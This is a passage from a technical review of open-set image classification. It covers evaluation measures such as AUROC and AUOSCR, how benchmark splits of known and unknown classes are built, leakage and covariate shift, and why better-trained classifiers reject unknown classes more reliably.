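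Real results can change order too. On the easy bird species, a method called GCPL had an AUROC of 85.0% and a closed-set accuracy of 82.5%. Another, ARPL+, had a lower AUROC of 83.5% but labelled 85.9% of the known birds correctly. By AUOSCR, ARPL+ is ahead, with 76.0% against 74.7%. (Both methods train the network to arrange its features around learned points.)

### When a good area has no usable threshold

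Suppose 1% of unknown inputs score higher than every known input, and the other 99% score lower than every known input. AUROC is 0.99, and so is AUOSCR if the classifier labels every known input correctly. But a user who can tolerate accepting only one unknown in a thousand has no usable threshold, because any threshold strict enough to meet that limit also rejects every known input.

Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with an ordinary softmax loss and tested it on Devanagari characters. Its correct classification rate was 0.90 at a false positive rate of 0.1, but only 0.08 at a false positive rate of 0.01, and zero at 0.001.

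*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with networks trained on parts of ImageNet. Where the known and unknown classes were similar, MSP on an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.80, but no threshold gave an FPR of 1% or less. Many softmax probabilities were equal to 1 at any reasonable precision, so no threshold could separate them. Logits have no upper limit where values can bunch together, so MLS on the same network reached an FPR of 1%, with a CCR of 0.21.

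Their results also bear on the claim that MLS does about as well as anything else. MLS had the highest AUROC in each of their test set-ups. In one, the known classes were dog breeds and the unknown ones were unrelated things such as vehicles and food. An ordinary network there had an AUROC of 0.97 with MLS and 0.92 with OpenMax, the distance-based method of Bendale and Boult. At an FPR of 10%, MLS also had the higher CCR, 0.66 against 0.62. But OpenMax had the higher CCR at 1%, 0.55 against 0.50, and at 0.1%, 0.28 against 0.14. Which method is better therefore depends on how many accepted unknowns the user can tolerate, and anyone with a strict limit would have chosen the wrong method by looking at AUROC alone.

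AUOSCR doesn't solve this, because it averages over the whole range of FPR from 0 to 1. The part of the curve below an FPR of 0.01 can contribute at most 0.01 to the area, even if it's the only part that matters to the user. *OpenAUC* acknowledges the problem, using self-driving as an example, and suggests measuring the area over a limited range of FPR.

The paper does prove a guarantee for individual thresholds. If OpenAUC is $k$ and the system rejects a share $a$ of known inputs, then it rejects at least $1 - (1-k)/a$ of unknown inputs. This bound is correct but weak, since a system would need an OpenAUC of 0.995 to guarantee rejecting 90% of unknowns while rejecting 5% of knowns. For the worked example at 0.55, where $k$ is 0.64 and $a$ is 0.2, the bound is negative.

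Bisgin and colleagues refuse to compute AUOSCR because it gives no threshold and because the curves of different methods stop at different points on the FPR axis when scores pile up at 1. The pair count still gives a number in that case, but the number depends on how the program treats ties. If a correctly labelled known input and an unknown one both score exactly 1, a strict comparison counts the pair as 0, while many AUROC programs count it as a half. Bisgin and colleagues also point out that many papers report a single "OSCR" number without explaining how it was computed. Four of these researchers later worked with van den Bergh on the 2026 paper, which relies mainly on AUOSCR and on operational open-set accuracy, measured at one chosen threshold.

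### Which numbers to report

Closed-set accuracy, AUROC and AUOSCR are best reported together, because AUOSCR alone doesn't show whether the classifier or the rejection score needs improvement. An AUOSCR of 0.64 could come from a classifier that mislabels 36% of known inputs but separates known from unknown perfectly, or from one that labels every known input correctly but has an AUROC of 0.64. The first needs a better classifier and the second a better rejection score. Van den Bergh and colleagues also argue for reporting several measures, because most postprocessors don't change the network's predicted class. Closed-set accuracy is therefore identical for all of them, and AUROC measures only how well they separate known from unknown.

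Researchers should also report the CCR at a few stated values of FPR, including the strictest one that the application requires, and note any value that no threshold reaches. The lowest FPR above zero that a test can measure depends on its number of unknown inputs. With five, it is 0.2. Dhamija and colleagues left the entries for an FPR of 0.0001 empty in a test with 4,500 unknown images, because accepting even one image would have put the FPR above that rate.

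CCR is an average over known inputs, and *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* warns that it can be biased when some classes have more test inputs than others. If the first four known inputs in the example are cats and the fifth is a dog, a CCR of 0.6 at a threshold of 0.55 hides the fact that the system rejects the only dog. Even when classes are the same size, the average can hide poor results for one of them. In a digit test by van den Bergh and colleagues, the CCR for the digit 1 was as low as 58% with some combinations of training method and score, while for every digit except 1 and 9 it was above 96%. A table of CCR by class, at the threshold the system will use, would show these differences.

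## Choosing the unknown classes for a test

To test rejection, researchers usually hold back some classes of a labelled dataset from training. A classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses will probably reject teapots more reliably than raccoons, so the choice of held-back classes can change the result a great deal.

### The small standard splits

The standard tests come from *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson et al., 2018). In one, researchers train on six of the ten classes in CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and treat the other four as unknown. They do the same with the ten digits in MNIST and in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 have four known classes from CIFAR10 and 10 or 50 unknown ones from CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The hardest of these tests has 20 known and 180 unknown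 classes from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Researchers repeat each test with five different splits and average the results.

The traditional measure of a test's difficulty is openness, which Scheirer and colleagues introduced. It depends only on the number of classes:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{training}}}{N_{\text{testing}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{training}}$ is the number of classes in training, $N_{\text{testing}}$ is the total number of known and unknown classes in the test, and $N_{\text{target}}$ is the number the classifier should name. With six known and four unknown classes, openness is $1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or about 13%. With no unknown classes, it is zero.

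| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 6 | 4 | 13% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 63% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57% |

Openness is a poor guide to difficulty. Vaze and colleagues tested classifiers for the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes on 1,000 randomly chosen unknown classes and then on 10,000. This raised openness from 18% to 59%, but AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. Replacing 1,000 unknown classes that were dissimilar to the known ones with 1,000 similar ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, although openness stayed at 18%. Results on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 were also so close that Vaze and colleagues left CIFAR+10 out of a plot to keep it readable.

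The number of unknown classes has little effect on AUROC because, if every unknown class has the same number of test images, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the separate classes. Adding more randomly chosen classes makes this average more stable but doesn't tend to raise or lower it. The F-measure, which Scheirer and colleagues used, falls when a test contains more unknown images, so openness made more sense for their experiments.

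The small splits also leave it unclear what counts as a new class. In one CIFAR+10 test, the known classes might be airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and the unknown ones might include bicycle, bee, porcupine and baby. Vaze and colleagues doubt that a network can learn from four such classes what makes an object a different kind. The network may reject the porcupine only because the picture has unfamiliar colours and textures. Bisgin and colleagues similarly complain that known and unknown classes in small tests usually look so different that the task is closer to OOD detection.

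### Choosing classes by similarity

Vaze and colleagues designed the Semantic Shift Benchmark to control how much the unknown classes resemble the known ones. In its ImageNet part, the 1,000 standard classes are known, and the unknown classes come from a larger version of ImageNet with about 11,000 categories. ImageNet arranges its categories in a tree, where "elephant" sits below "placental", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them. Vaze and colleagues added up the distances from each candidate unknown class to all 1,000 known classes, sorted the candidates by this total, and selected 1,000 for an Easy set and 1,000 for a Hard one.

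A candidate class with a low total distance is close to the known classes on average, but it may not be very close to any of them. Suppose there are ten known classes. A candidate that is 2 steps from one of them and 12 from each of the others has a total of 110. Another that is 8 steps from each of the ten has a total of 80, so it counts as harder, even though the first candidate is much closer to one known class. The Easy set can therefore contain classes that are easily mistaken for a known one.

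The rest of the benchmark uses three datasets, one of bird species, one of car models and one of aircraft variants. Within each dataset, every class is a variant of the same thing, which makes it much clearer what a new class is. The datasets also come with labelled attributes. Each bird photograph, for example, has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues calculated how often each attribute appears in each species, then compared these frequencies to grade the unknown species by their similarity to the known ones.

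| Dataset | Known | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Cars | 98 | 76 | – | 22 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |

Vaze and colleagues merge the Medium and Hard classes when they report results and call the combined set "Hard". Their "Hard" figure for birds therefore covers 68 species and isn't comparable with a figure for only the 34 hardest.

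*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* objects that this ImageNet split is based on visual similarity and that its selection criteria are unclear. The objection seems mistaken, since Vaze and colleagues describe the tree distances. The paper's own protocols differ in more useful ways, because they divide the 1,000 standard classes themselves, using the same kind of tree, and include known unknowns for methods that need examples of things to reject.

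| Protocol | Known classes | Known unknowns | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dog classes | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 of the same mixture | 164 of the same mixture |

In P1, naming the known classes is hard because many dog breeds look alike, but rejecting the unknown ones is easy because a dog has little in common with a vehicle. P3 is the reverse. Its known classes are fairly distinct from one another, but all its groups of classes come from the same branches of the tree, so an unknown class may have close relatives among the known ones. P2 lies between the two. Its unknown animals are not dogs but share features such as fur with them, and it is small enough for researchers to try many settings. Calculated without the known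 unknowns, openness is 24% for P1, 28% for P2 and 19% for P3, so it is lowest for the protocol where rejection is hardest.

In all three protocols, the unknown classes appear only in the test, so researchers can't use them to choose settings. The known unknowns appear in training and again, with new images, in the test. Researchers can then check whether a method has learned to reject unfamiliar classes or only the ones it saw in training.

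Bisgin and colleagues, who include some of the designers of these protocols, point out that the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark has no known unknowns and takes a lot of compute to train on. Because all 1,000 of its diverse classes are known, the unknown classes also can't be very different from the known ones.

### Taking the unknown images from another dataset

Researchers in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually take their unknown images from other datasets. This lets them train one network on a whole dataset and test it on many others, whereas each open-set split needs a new network. However, images from another dataset may also differ in resolution, style or subject matter, so the test mixes semantic shift with covariate shift.

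Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, trained a network on 500 ImageNet classes and compared unknowns from outside ImageNet with the 500 classes they had held back. With MSP as the rejection score, AUROC was 97.6% against random noise, 82.3% against photographs of scenes from another dataset, Places, and 78.5% against the held-back classes. With a score based on distance from the class averages in feature space, the Places images (59.2%) were harder to reject than the held-back classes (68.9%).

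Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained a network on some CIFAR10 classes and recorded the largest activation at several depths. The early layers responded to the held-back classes much as they did to the known ones, and differences appeared only in later layers. Some images from other datasets, such as the house numbers in SVHN, produced different activations even in the early layers. Those layers respond mainly to edges and textures, so a detector could identify these images without any information about what they show.

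Wang and colleagues also tested whether methods that do well on out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks do well on open-set benchmarks. They combined three ways of training a network with about a dozen scoring rules. The OOD test used CIFAR10 as the known data and six other datasets as unknown. The open-set test used the standard splits of CIFAR10, CIFAR+10, CIFAR+50 and TinyImageNet. They report a strong correlation between the two sets of results. For the eleven scoring rules they tried on an ordinarily trained network, the averages give a rank correlation of about 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. Several of these rules are variants of one another, so this is weaker evidence than eleven independent methods would provide. One rule, GODIN, came first on the OOD test but sixth on the open-set splits.

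Rankings can change much more with the size of the dataset. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides a shared code library with 35 methods and nine benchmarks, four for open-set recognition, four for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and one for anomaly detection. The library separates "near" unknown datasets, which resemble the known data, from "far" ones. For CIFAR10, the near datasets are CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones include digits, textures and scenes.

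In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to ImageNet and found that no method was best everywhere. KNN, which scores an input by its distance to the nearest training examples in feature space, was the best postprocessor on the near datasets for CIFAR10, with an AUROC of 90.6%. On the near datasets for ImageNet, its AUROC was 71.1%, below the 76.0% of plain MSP. ASH, which removes many of a network's activations before computing a score, did worse than KNN on CIFAR10, at 75.3%, but had the best result on ImageNet, at 78.2%.

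"Near" has a slightly different meaning in the two cases, though. Zhang and colleagues found the 1,000 ImageNet classes too diverse to grade other datasets by meaning, so they graded those datasets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Their near group consists of the Semantic Shift Benchmark's Hard set, which has 980 classes, and NINCO, a hand-picked collection of 5,879 images.

### Separating the two kinds of shift

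Wang and colleagues studied the shifts separately, using the Semantic Shift Benchmark for new classes and other datasets for changes in appearance. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to photographs of known classes, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of them. Waterbirds places known birds on new backgrounds. Wang and colleagues treated the altered images as ones a detector should flag, because a classifier is less likely to classify them correctly. Their example is a driving system that learned to recognise cars by day and then has to work at night.

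With MLS on an ordinary network, AUROC was 86.7% for detecting the artistic renditions, 80.3% for the Easy unknown classes of ImageNet and 75.1% for the Hard ones. The score therefore separated drawings of known things from ordinary photographs better than it separated unknown things from known ones. This is a problem for open-set recognition because the system should still classify a drawing of a horse as a horse.

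Zhang and colleagues reverse the correct answer for some of the same images. In their "full-spectrum" tests, damaged and artistic images of known classes count as known, and the detector loses credit for rejecting them. They report that this is a significant challenge for all current methods. Their test is closer to open-set recognition as Vaze and colleagues define it, though it doesn't score whether the classifier assigns these images to the correct class.

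Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy as a compromise. Accepting an image counts as correct if the classifier gives it the right label, and rejecting an image from the shifted data counts as correct if the classifier would have given it the wrong one. The system should therefore always reject a raccoon, because every known label is wrong for it, but should reject a drawn horse only if the classifier fails to recognise it.

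Suppose a test has ten drawings of horses, and the classifier would label six of them correctly. At some threshold, the system accepts five of those six and one of the other four. The measure counts the five correct labels and the three rejections of drawings that would have been mislabeled, which gives 0.8. A system that rejected all ten would score 0.4, even though it would detect covariate shift perfectly.

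This is a sensible goal for a system that can hand difficult images to a person, but it is partly the goal of classification with a reject option. Rejecting a horse counts as a success if the classifier would have called it a dog. Wang and colleagues also average the measure over many thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. The different scores have nearly the same averages. On an ordinary network, MSP had 0.661 and MLS had 0.658.

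### Unknown images that are not unknown

A test can give misleading results if some of its "unknown" images belong to known classes. When Yang and colleagues built OpenOOD, they removed 1,207 of the 10,000 TinyImageNet test images (about 12%) from the CIFAR10 test because those images showed CIFAR10 classes. For the CIFAR100 test, they removed 2,502 (about 25%).

Errors on this scale can have a large effect on AUROC. If a detector separates known from unknown perfectly, but 12% of the "unknown" images are mislabelled and score like any other known image, it would rank 88% of the known-unknown pairs correctly and about half of the rest, giving an AUROC of 94%. With 25% mislabelled, its AUROC would be 87.5%. A method that wrongly rejected more of the mislabelled images could even appear better.

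Zhang and colleagues leave out resized versions of TinyImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scenes, because obvious artefacts make the images trivial to detect as out-of-distribution (OOD). Wang and colleagues included the resized LSUN images among the six OOD datasets in their comparison.

Another problem arises when the known unknowns in training overlap with the unknown classes in the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of OpenOOD had this fault, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. They now keep the two sets of classes separate and use a third set for tuning.

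A method can look better than it is when the unknowns used in training and testing come from the same source, even if their classes are separate. Roady and colleagues trained a second network with images from Places as known unknowns. With MSP, its AUROC rose from 82.3% to 91.0% on Places, but by only one point, to 79.5%, on the held-back ImageNet classes.

### Classes that the network met in pretraining

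Researchers pretrain many networks on a large general dataset before training them on the known classes. If that dataset includes the test's unknown classes, the network has already been trained on examples of them. The second stage of training removes the old labels, but the features learned for those classes may remain.

Vaze and colleagues tested a vision transformer (ViT), a type of image network, pretrained on the full ImageNet database. It departed from the general relationship they found between accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones. They point out that its pretraining data included categories from both the Easy and Hard sets, so its results may be weak evidence of how it would handle a class it had never seen. Measuring how much this exposure helped would require pretraining the same network again without those categories.

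The same concern affected their tests on birds, cars and aircraft. Researchers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet for such datasets, but ImageNet contains some of the same classes. Vaze and colleagues instead used a network pretrained on Places without labels. Photographs of scenes probably include some cars and birds too, but the network was trained without labels that distinguish one model or species from another.

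P1 to P3 are especially vulnerable to this kind of leakage because their unknown classes come from the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Any ready-made network with standard ImageNet training has learned all of them, so a valid test needs a network trained from scratch on the protocol's own training classes. The ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark doesn't require this extra training, since it can use any ready-made network trained only on the 1,000 standard classes.

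## Starting from an accurate ordinary classifier

Vaze and colleagues found that networks with higher closed-set accuracy generally had higher AUROC too. One might reasonably have expected the opposite, because training tailors a network's features to the known classes. Training an ordinary network better brought it level with the best specialised methods of the time.

### Accuracy and AUROC across networks

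They first tried three ways of training a network on five of the small standard tests. One was ordinary training, with MSP as the rejection score. The others were ARPL, which arranges features around learned points, and ARPL+CS, which adds generated examples of confusing inputs. They then compared networks of quite different designs on ImageNet, as well as several from the ResNet family. The table gives the Pearson correlation between accuracy and AUROC, where 1 means the results lie on a rising straight line.

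| What varies | Unknown classes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and training method | Small standard tests | 0.95 |
| Network design | ImageNet, Hard | 0.88 |
| Network design | ImageNet, Easy | 0.63 |
| Network within the ResNet family | ImageNet, Hard | 0.99 |
| Network within the ResNet family | ImageNet, Easy | 1.00 |

The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because it pools different datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to name and easy to tell from other digits, while TinyImageNet is hard on both counts. The correlation would therefore be high even if better accuracy did nothing for rejection within any one dataset. Across the five TinyImageNet splits, the accuracy of the ordinary network had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, but its AUROC had one of only 1.4. A straight line fitted to those five results can't rise by more than about 0.3 points of AUROC per point of accuracy.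 (The splits also have different unknown classes, so this isn't a clean comparison either.)

The ImageNet results avoid this problem because every network has the same 1,000 known classes. But accuracy accounts for only about 40% of the variation in AUROC on the Easy classes (a correlation of 0.63). The fit is almost perfect within the ResNet family, but a larger network may have better features for both tasks without one improvement causing the other. Vaze and colleagues noticed that the trend on the small tests was less clear at very high accuracies.

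### Improving one network

Vaze and colleagues kept the same small network and TinyImageNet splits and changed the training one step at a time. This is the more useful experiment for a developer who wants to know what happens to rejection when a particular classifier improves.

| Change, added to those above | Accuracy | AUROC | AUOSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data, MSP | 64.3 | 68.9 | 51.4 |
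| MLS instead of MSP | 64.3 | 69.6 | 50.7 |
| 200 passes, smoothly falling learning rate | 77.7 | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| Stronger random distortions of the images | 79.8 | 76.6 | 67.3 |
| 600 passes, learning rate restarted twice | 82.5 | 78.2 | 70.3 |
| Gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | 82.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 | 74.3 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 | 76.1 |

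Accuracy and AUROC have a correlation of 0.93 here, but the AUROC gain per point of accuracy varies a lot. The longer training and new learning-rate schedule in the third row raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2, while label smoothing raised accuracy by only 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6. Most of label smoothing's AUROC gain therefore probably didn't come from the extra accuracy.

Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and label smoothing spreads part of that target over all the classes. Vaze and colleagues chose the amount by accuracy on held-out images of known classes, without using any unknown images. The best amount was zero on every dataset except TinyImageNet, where it was 0.9. This is an extreme setting. On the usual definition, with 20 classes, the target would be 0.145 for the correct class and 0.045 for each of the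 others. Label smoothing therefore produced the largest jump in AUROC after the first few steps, but it didn't help on the other five tests.

The reported AUROC on TinyImageNet rose from 57.7% to 83.0%, but 11 of those 25 points came from replacing an undertrained baseline. Earlier papers had copied the 57.7% from Neal, Olson and colleagues, who trained for 30 passes. Vaze and colleagues got 68.9% from their simplest set-up with 100 passes. Across all six tests, the average AUROC rose by 15.6 points, of which about 13.9 came from better training and 1.7 from using MLS instead of MSP.

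Vaze and colleagues then retrained two specialised methods with the same improved recipe. ARPL+CS rose from 78.2% to 82.5% on TinyImageNet. Its average over the six tests was within 0.03 points of the retrained ordinary network with MLS, but it took 7.5 hours to train on each TinyImageNet split, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary network. OSRCI, which trains on generated images as stand-ins for unknown classes, gained 17 points on CIFAR10 but reached only 62.6% on TinyImageNet, so a good recipe doesn't make every method competitive. A third method, OpenHybrid, did much worse than its published results when Vaze and colleagues retrained it, probably because its developers had used more than ten times as many training passes. Its published 95.0% on CIFAR10 is still higher than the 93.6% of MLS.

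On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, they compared MLS with ARPL+, the retrained version of ARPL without the generated examples, which required too much computation at that scale. The AUROC figures for cars come from Wang and colleagues, who call the specialised method ARPL+CS.

| Dataset | ARPL+, Easy / Hard | MLS, Easy / Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83.5 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 79.3 |
| Cars | 94.8 / 83.6 | 94.0 / 82.2 |
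| Aircraft | 87.0 / 77.7 | 90.7 / 82.3 |
| ImageNet | 79.3 / 74.0 | 78.7 / 72.8 |

Vaze and colleagues describe the two as comparable, which is fair for cars and ImageNet but somewhat understates MLS's performance on birds and aircraft. The bird result also shows that accuracy doesn't determine AUROC. The two networks labelled 85.9% and 86.2% of known birds correctly, yet their AUROCs on the Easy species differed by almost 5 points.

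I would treat these experiments more as a guide to comparing methods than as evidence of a general law about accuracy. Vaze and colleagues point out that new methods were often trained with careful tuning and published without their closed-set accuracy, so nobody could tell how much of a gain came from the method itself.

 A new method should therefore face an ordinary network that has had equally good training.

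### Why the maximum logit can beat the maximum probability

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an image with logits of 4, 1 and 0.5 and an image with logits of 1, −2 and −2.5 both get a top-class probability of 0.93. Their maximum logit scores (MLS) are 4 and 1, so a threshold of 2 accepts the first image and rejects the second.

This helps only if unknown images tend to resemble the second case. To find out, Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six CIFAR10 classes, without the constants $b_k$, and tracked the average feature magnitude of test images during training. Known and unknown images started out with similar magnitudes, but those of the known images then grew much more. Their explanation starts from the usual training loss, called cross-entropy, for an image whose correct class is $c$:

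$$L = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Suppose the logits are 2, 0 and 0. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.24, and doubling the length of the feature vector cuts it to 0.04. If the second class is correct, the loss is 2.24. Doubling the length raises it to 4.04, while halving the length lowers it to 1.55. Training therefore lengthens the feature vectors of images the network classifies correctly and tends to shorten those of images it gets wrong. Vaze and colleagues infer that a better-trained network separates the two groups more widely, and that images from new classes will behave like the ones that are hard to classify. Using the feature vector's length alone as a rejection score also worked well in this experiment.

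Heavy label smoothing doesn't fit this account very well. With targets of 0.145 for the correct class and 0.045 for each of the others, the loss is lowest when the correct logit is only 1.17 above the rest, so the loss no longer keeps falling as feature vectors grow longer. Yet retraining improved results more on TinyImageNet, where Vaze and colleagues used such smoothing, than on any of the other five tests. Scoring with MLS instead of MSP added just 0.3 points there, compared with 3.5 on CIFAR10.

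The advantage of MLS over MSP nearly disappears on larger tests of new classes. Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 80.7% for both scores on the ImageNet and bird parts of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. But on artistic renditions of known ImageNet classes, switching from MSP to MLS raised AUROC from 80.5% to 86.7%. At this scale, the extra information in the logits mostly reflected changes in appearance, which an open-set classifier should ignore.

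MLS and MSP also differ when an image falls between two known classes. Logits of 6, 5.8 and 0 give a maximum probability of 0.55 but a maximum logit of 6, so MLS accepts the image. That is correct if the image shows a known class, but the predicted label may well be wrong. MSP tends to give mislabelled images low scores, which raises AUOSCR. This probably explains why MLS raised AUROC but lowered AUOSCR in the second row of the training table.

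### The calibration argument

The theoretical case that Vaze and colleagues make, from accuracy through calibration to rejection, has four steps:

1. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a confidence of $p$, it labels a share $p$ correctly.
2. With infinite data, a network that reaches the minimum of the cross-entropy loss is perfectly calibrated.
3. A network with fewer test errors is probably closer to that minimum, so it should be better calibrated.
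4. If low confidence indicates a new class, a better-calibrated network should be better at detecting new classes.

The second step is mathematically sound, but the third is an assumption. A classifier that always assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three equally common classes is perfectly calibrated but right only a third of the time. A classifier that is right 90% of the time but always reports a confidence of 1 is accurate but badly calibrated.

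The argument fails at the fourth step, because calibration on known classes doesn't constrain a network's confidence on images from other classes. Two networks could have identical outputs for every cat, dog and horse, with top probabilities between 0.5 and 0.95, while one gives every raccoon a top probability of 0.99 and the other gives every raccoon 0.40. They would be equally accurate and equally well calibrated on the known classes, but the first would have an AUROC of 0 for detecting raccoons and the second an AUROC of 1.

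AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. The argument also can't explain the success of MLS, because a logit isn't a probability and has no calibration in this sense.

A simpler mechanism could explain part of the correlation. Known images that a network mislabels tend to have low scores, so a more accurate network has fewer known images that score below unknown ones. If correctly labelled images outscore 90% of unknown images and mislabelled ones outscore 50%, raising accuracy from 64% to 84% would raise AUROC from about 76% to 84%, even with no change in the scores of unknown images. The benefit would run out as accuracy approached 100%, which is consistent with the weaker trend at the top of the range.

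### Missing familiar features

The familiarity hypothesis, which Dietterich and Guyer proposed in 2022, offers another explanation for why unknown images have low feature magnitudes. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, a network responds to a lack of familiarity, because an unfamiliar image doesn't activate the pathways that known images do. The network doesn't need to detect anything new in the image. A raccoon gets a low score if it activates few of the features learned for cats, dogs and horses.

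If this is right, an unknown class will be hard to reject when it has all the features of a known one plus something extra. A zebra has the legs, mane and head of a horse, and its stripes may not lower the score for "horse". A known animal half hidden behind a fence could be rejected because some of its features aren't visible. More accurate networks would reject better if they learned more features of each known class, since an unknown image could then lack more of them. But a network can also be accurate by learning just a few features that separate the known classes from each other.

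In support of the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues found lower feature magnitudes for unknown images in both CIFAR10 and the bird dataset. A result from Vaze and colleagues is harder to explain. With a network trained on CIFAR100, MLS had an AUROC of 77.7% against CIFAR10 images but only 73.5% against random noise. Noise has no legs or fur, so it should have been easier to reject using a score based on familiar objects. Perhaps noise activates features that respond to texture. If so, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the network has found anything recognisable.

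### Near-known unknowns and stronger encoders

Chen and colleagues tested unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. They measured the share of unknown images that the system accepted, counting only those to which a classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9. On aircraft variants, replacing a ResNet50 encoder with the stronger DINOv2 raised this share from 48% to 87% with MSP. The share of known images that the system both accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10% to 50%.

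This is weaker evidence against Vaze and colleagues than it seems. The comparison covers one dataset and uses default thresholds, so the system with DINOv2 may simply have accepted more images of every kind. For MSP, the measure also selects images by the same score that the threshold is applied to, so any threshold of 0.9 or lower would give a share of 100%.

A stronger encoder didn't produce an especially accurate classifier here, either. Chen and colleagues kept DINOv2 fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. Its closed-set accuracy must lie between 72% and 78%, given the shares of known images it accepted and classified correctly and the shares it rejected. The aircraft network of Vaze and colleagues must have been at least 87% accurate, since AUOSCR can't exceed accuracy. With the fixed encoder, MLS had an AUROC of 56.5%, far below the 82.3% that Vaze and colleagues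 report even for their harder aircraft classes. MSP did better, at 64.8%. That makes sense if the advantage of MLS depends on training the features themselves with cross-entropy, because this encoder was never trained that way on these classes.

Their own method, EGUR-A, checks whether the class that the classifier proposes has enough evidence to accept the image. It makes four local checks:

- The image's features must be close enough to training examples of the proposed class.
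- They must be clearly closer to that class than to any other.
- Most of the nearest training examples must belong to the proposed class.
- The features must be closer to the average of that class than to the average of any other.

Each check gives a strength between 0 and 1, and the weakest one sets the local risk, so a strong result on one check can't make up for failure on another. EGUR-A then measures the residual, which is how far the features lie from the main directions in which known features vary. It accepts the image if a weighted average of the local and residual risks is low enough. This restores a limit around each known class, similar to that of Scheirer and colleagues, although the averaging makes it less strict. On ImageNet the local risk has a weight of only 0.2, so an image can fail a local check completely and still be accepted.

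The next table compares the methods at thresholds that reject the same share of known images. ViM is an existing score that also uses the residual.

| Dataset | Known images rejected | MSP | MLS | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 47% | 10% | 7% |
| ImageNet, Hard | 24% | 85% | 45% | 36% | 34% |

*Share of high-confidence unknown images accepted.*

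EGUR-A accepts the fewest of these images on all three datasets, but it rejects 70% of known aircraft, which few applications could tolerate. It also does worse than MSP on some broader measures. It accepted 11.6% of all unknown birds, compared with 9.7% for MSP, and its AUROC was 80.6%, compared with 85.2%. Its advantage is limited to the confident mistakes it was designed to prevent, which may be the most harmful ones if nobody reviews high-confidence outputs.

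### How far the link extends

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy and OOD detection rise together on small datasets, but that on large ones, one falls as the other rises. This seems to contradict the ImageNet results of Vaze and colleagues, but the two groups compared different things. Wang and colleagues compared training methods, and they studied OOD detection, which includes changes in appearance. There are also exceptions in their small-dataset results. On CIFAR10, a network trained with ARPL+CS was less accurate than an ordinary one (91.0% against 95.5%), but with MLS it had a higher average AUROC against six other datasets (95.1% against 94.4%).

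Theory about well-trained networks doesn't settle the question. In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the training loss reaches its minimum. In neural collapse, all the training images of a class have the same feature vector, and the vectors of different classes point as far apart as possible. Li and colleagues prove that the known classes still reach this arrangement if the network has extra outputs for classes without training images. The weight vectors of these empty classes merge into one, at right angles to those of the known classes, so fifty spare outputs would be no more useful than one.

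These theorems don't establish where a network will put an image from a new class, although tight, well-separated clusters of known images leave plenty of room for unknown ones. The theorems also fix the length of every feature vector at 1, which removes the magnitude that MLS relies on.

Results from outside photography are less encouraging, though they hardly test the link. Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, used electrical brain recordings from 206 people. They adapted a pretrained network to four common types of epileptic seizure and tested it on four rare ones. They also left out each common type in turn, training on the other three.

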